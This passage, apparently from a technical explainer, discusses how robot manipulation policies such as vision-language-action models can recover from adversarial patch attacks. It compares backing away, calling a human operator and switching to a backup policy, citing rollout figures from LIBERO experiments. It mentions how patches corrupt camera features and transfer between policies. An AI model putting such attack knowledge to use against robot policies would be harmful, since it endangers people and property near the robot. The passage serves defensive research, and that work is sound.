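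The robot used a small policy rather than a VLA, and the disturbances were not patches. It also chose the position to return to by comparing camera features, which a patch could corrupt. Using joint positions recorded before the alarm would be safer, if the path back is clear. Returning the arm doesn't put displaced objects back, and the policy will go wrong again if the patch is still in view and untreated.

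The benefit of backing away also varies between policies. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a fixed manoeuvre in which the robot pauses, sometimes lowers and opens the gripper, then retreats. For OpenVLA-OFT on a harder version of LIBERO, 14 of 66 failed rollouts had at least one moment from which continuing gave roughly an even chance of success. When the robot could either continue or use the manoeuvre, the number of rollouts with such a moment rose to 34. But in the noisiest test, the number was 51 of 87 when the robot continued and 41 when it used the manoeuvre.

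**Calling a person** lets somebody recognise the sticker and take it down, but it is too slow to be the only response, so the robot should hold its position in the meantime. Some situations are also hard for people to fix remotely. In *ARMADA* (2025), which combines failure detection with human control, a mug that the robot failed to hang up could fall on its side, where the human operator struggled to pick it up. ARMADA can therefore rewind the robot out of such situations.

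**Switching to another policy** lets the robot continue without help. The recovery adapter is one example, but it shares nearly all its parameters with the policy under attack. A less closely related backup might resist the patch better, since some patches, such as DRIFT's, transfer poorly between policies. The backup would start from wherever the first policy left the arm, so the robot may need to back away before switching.
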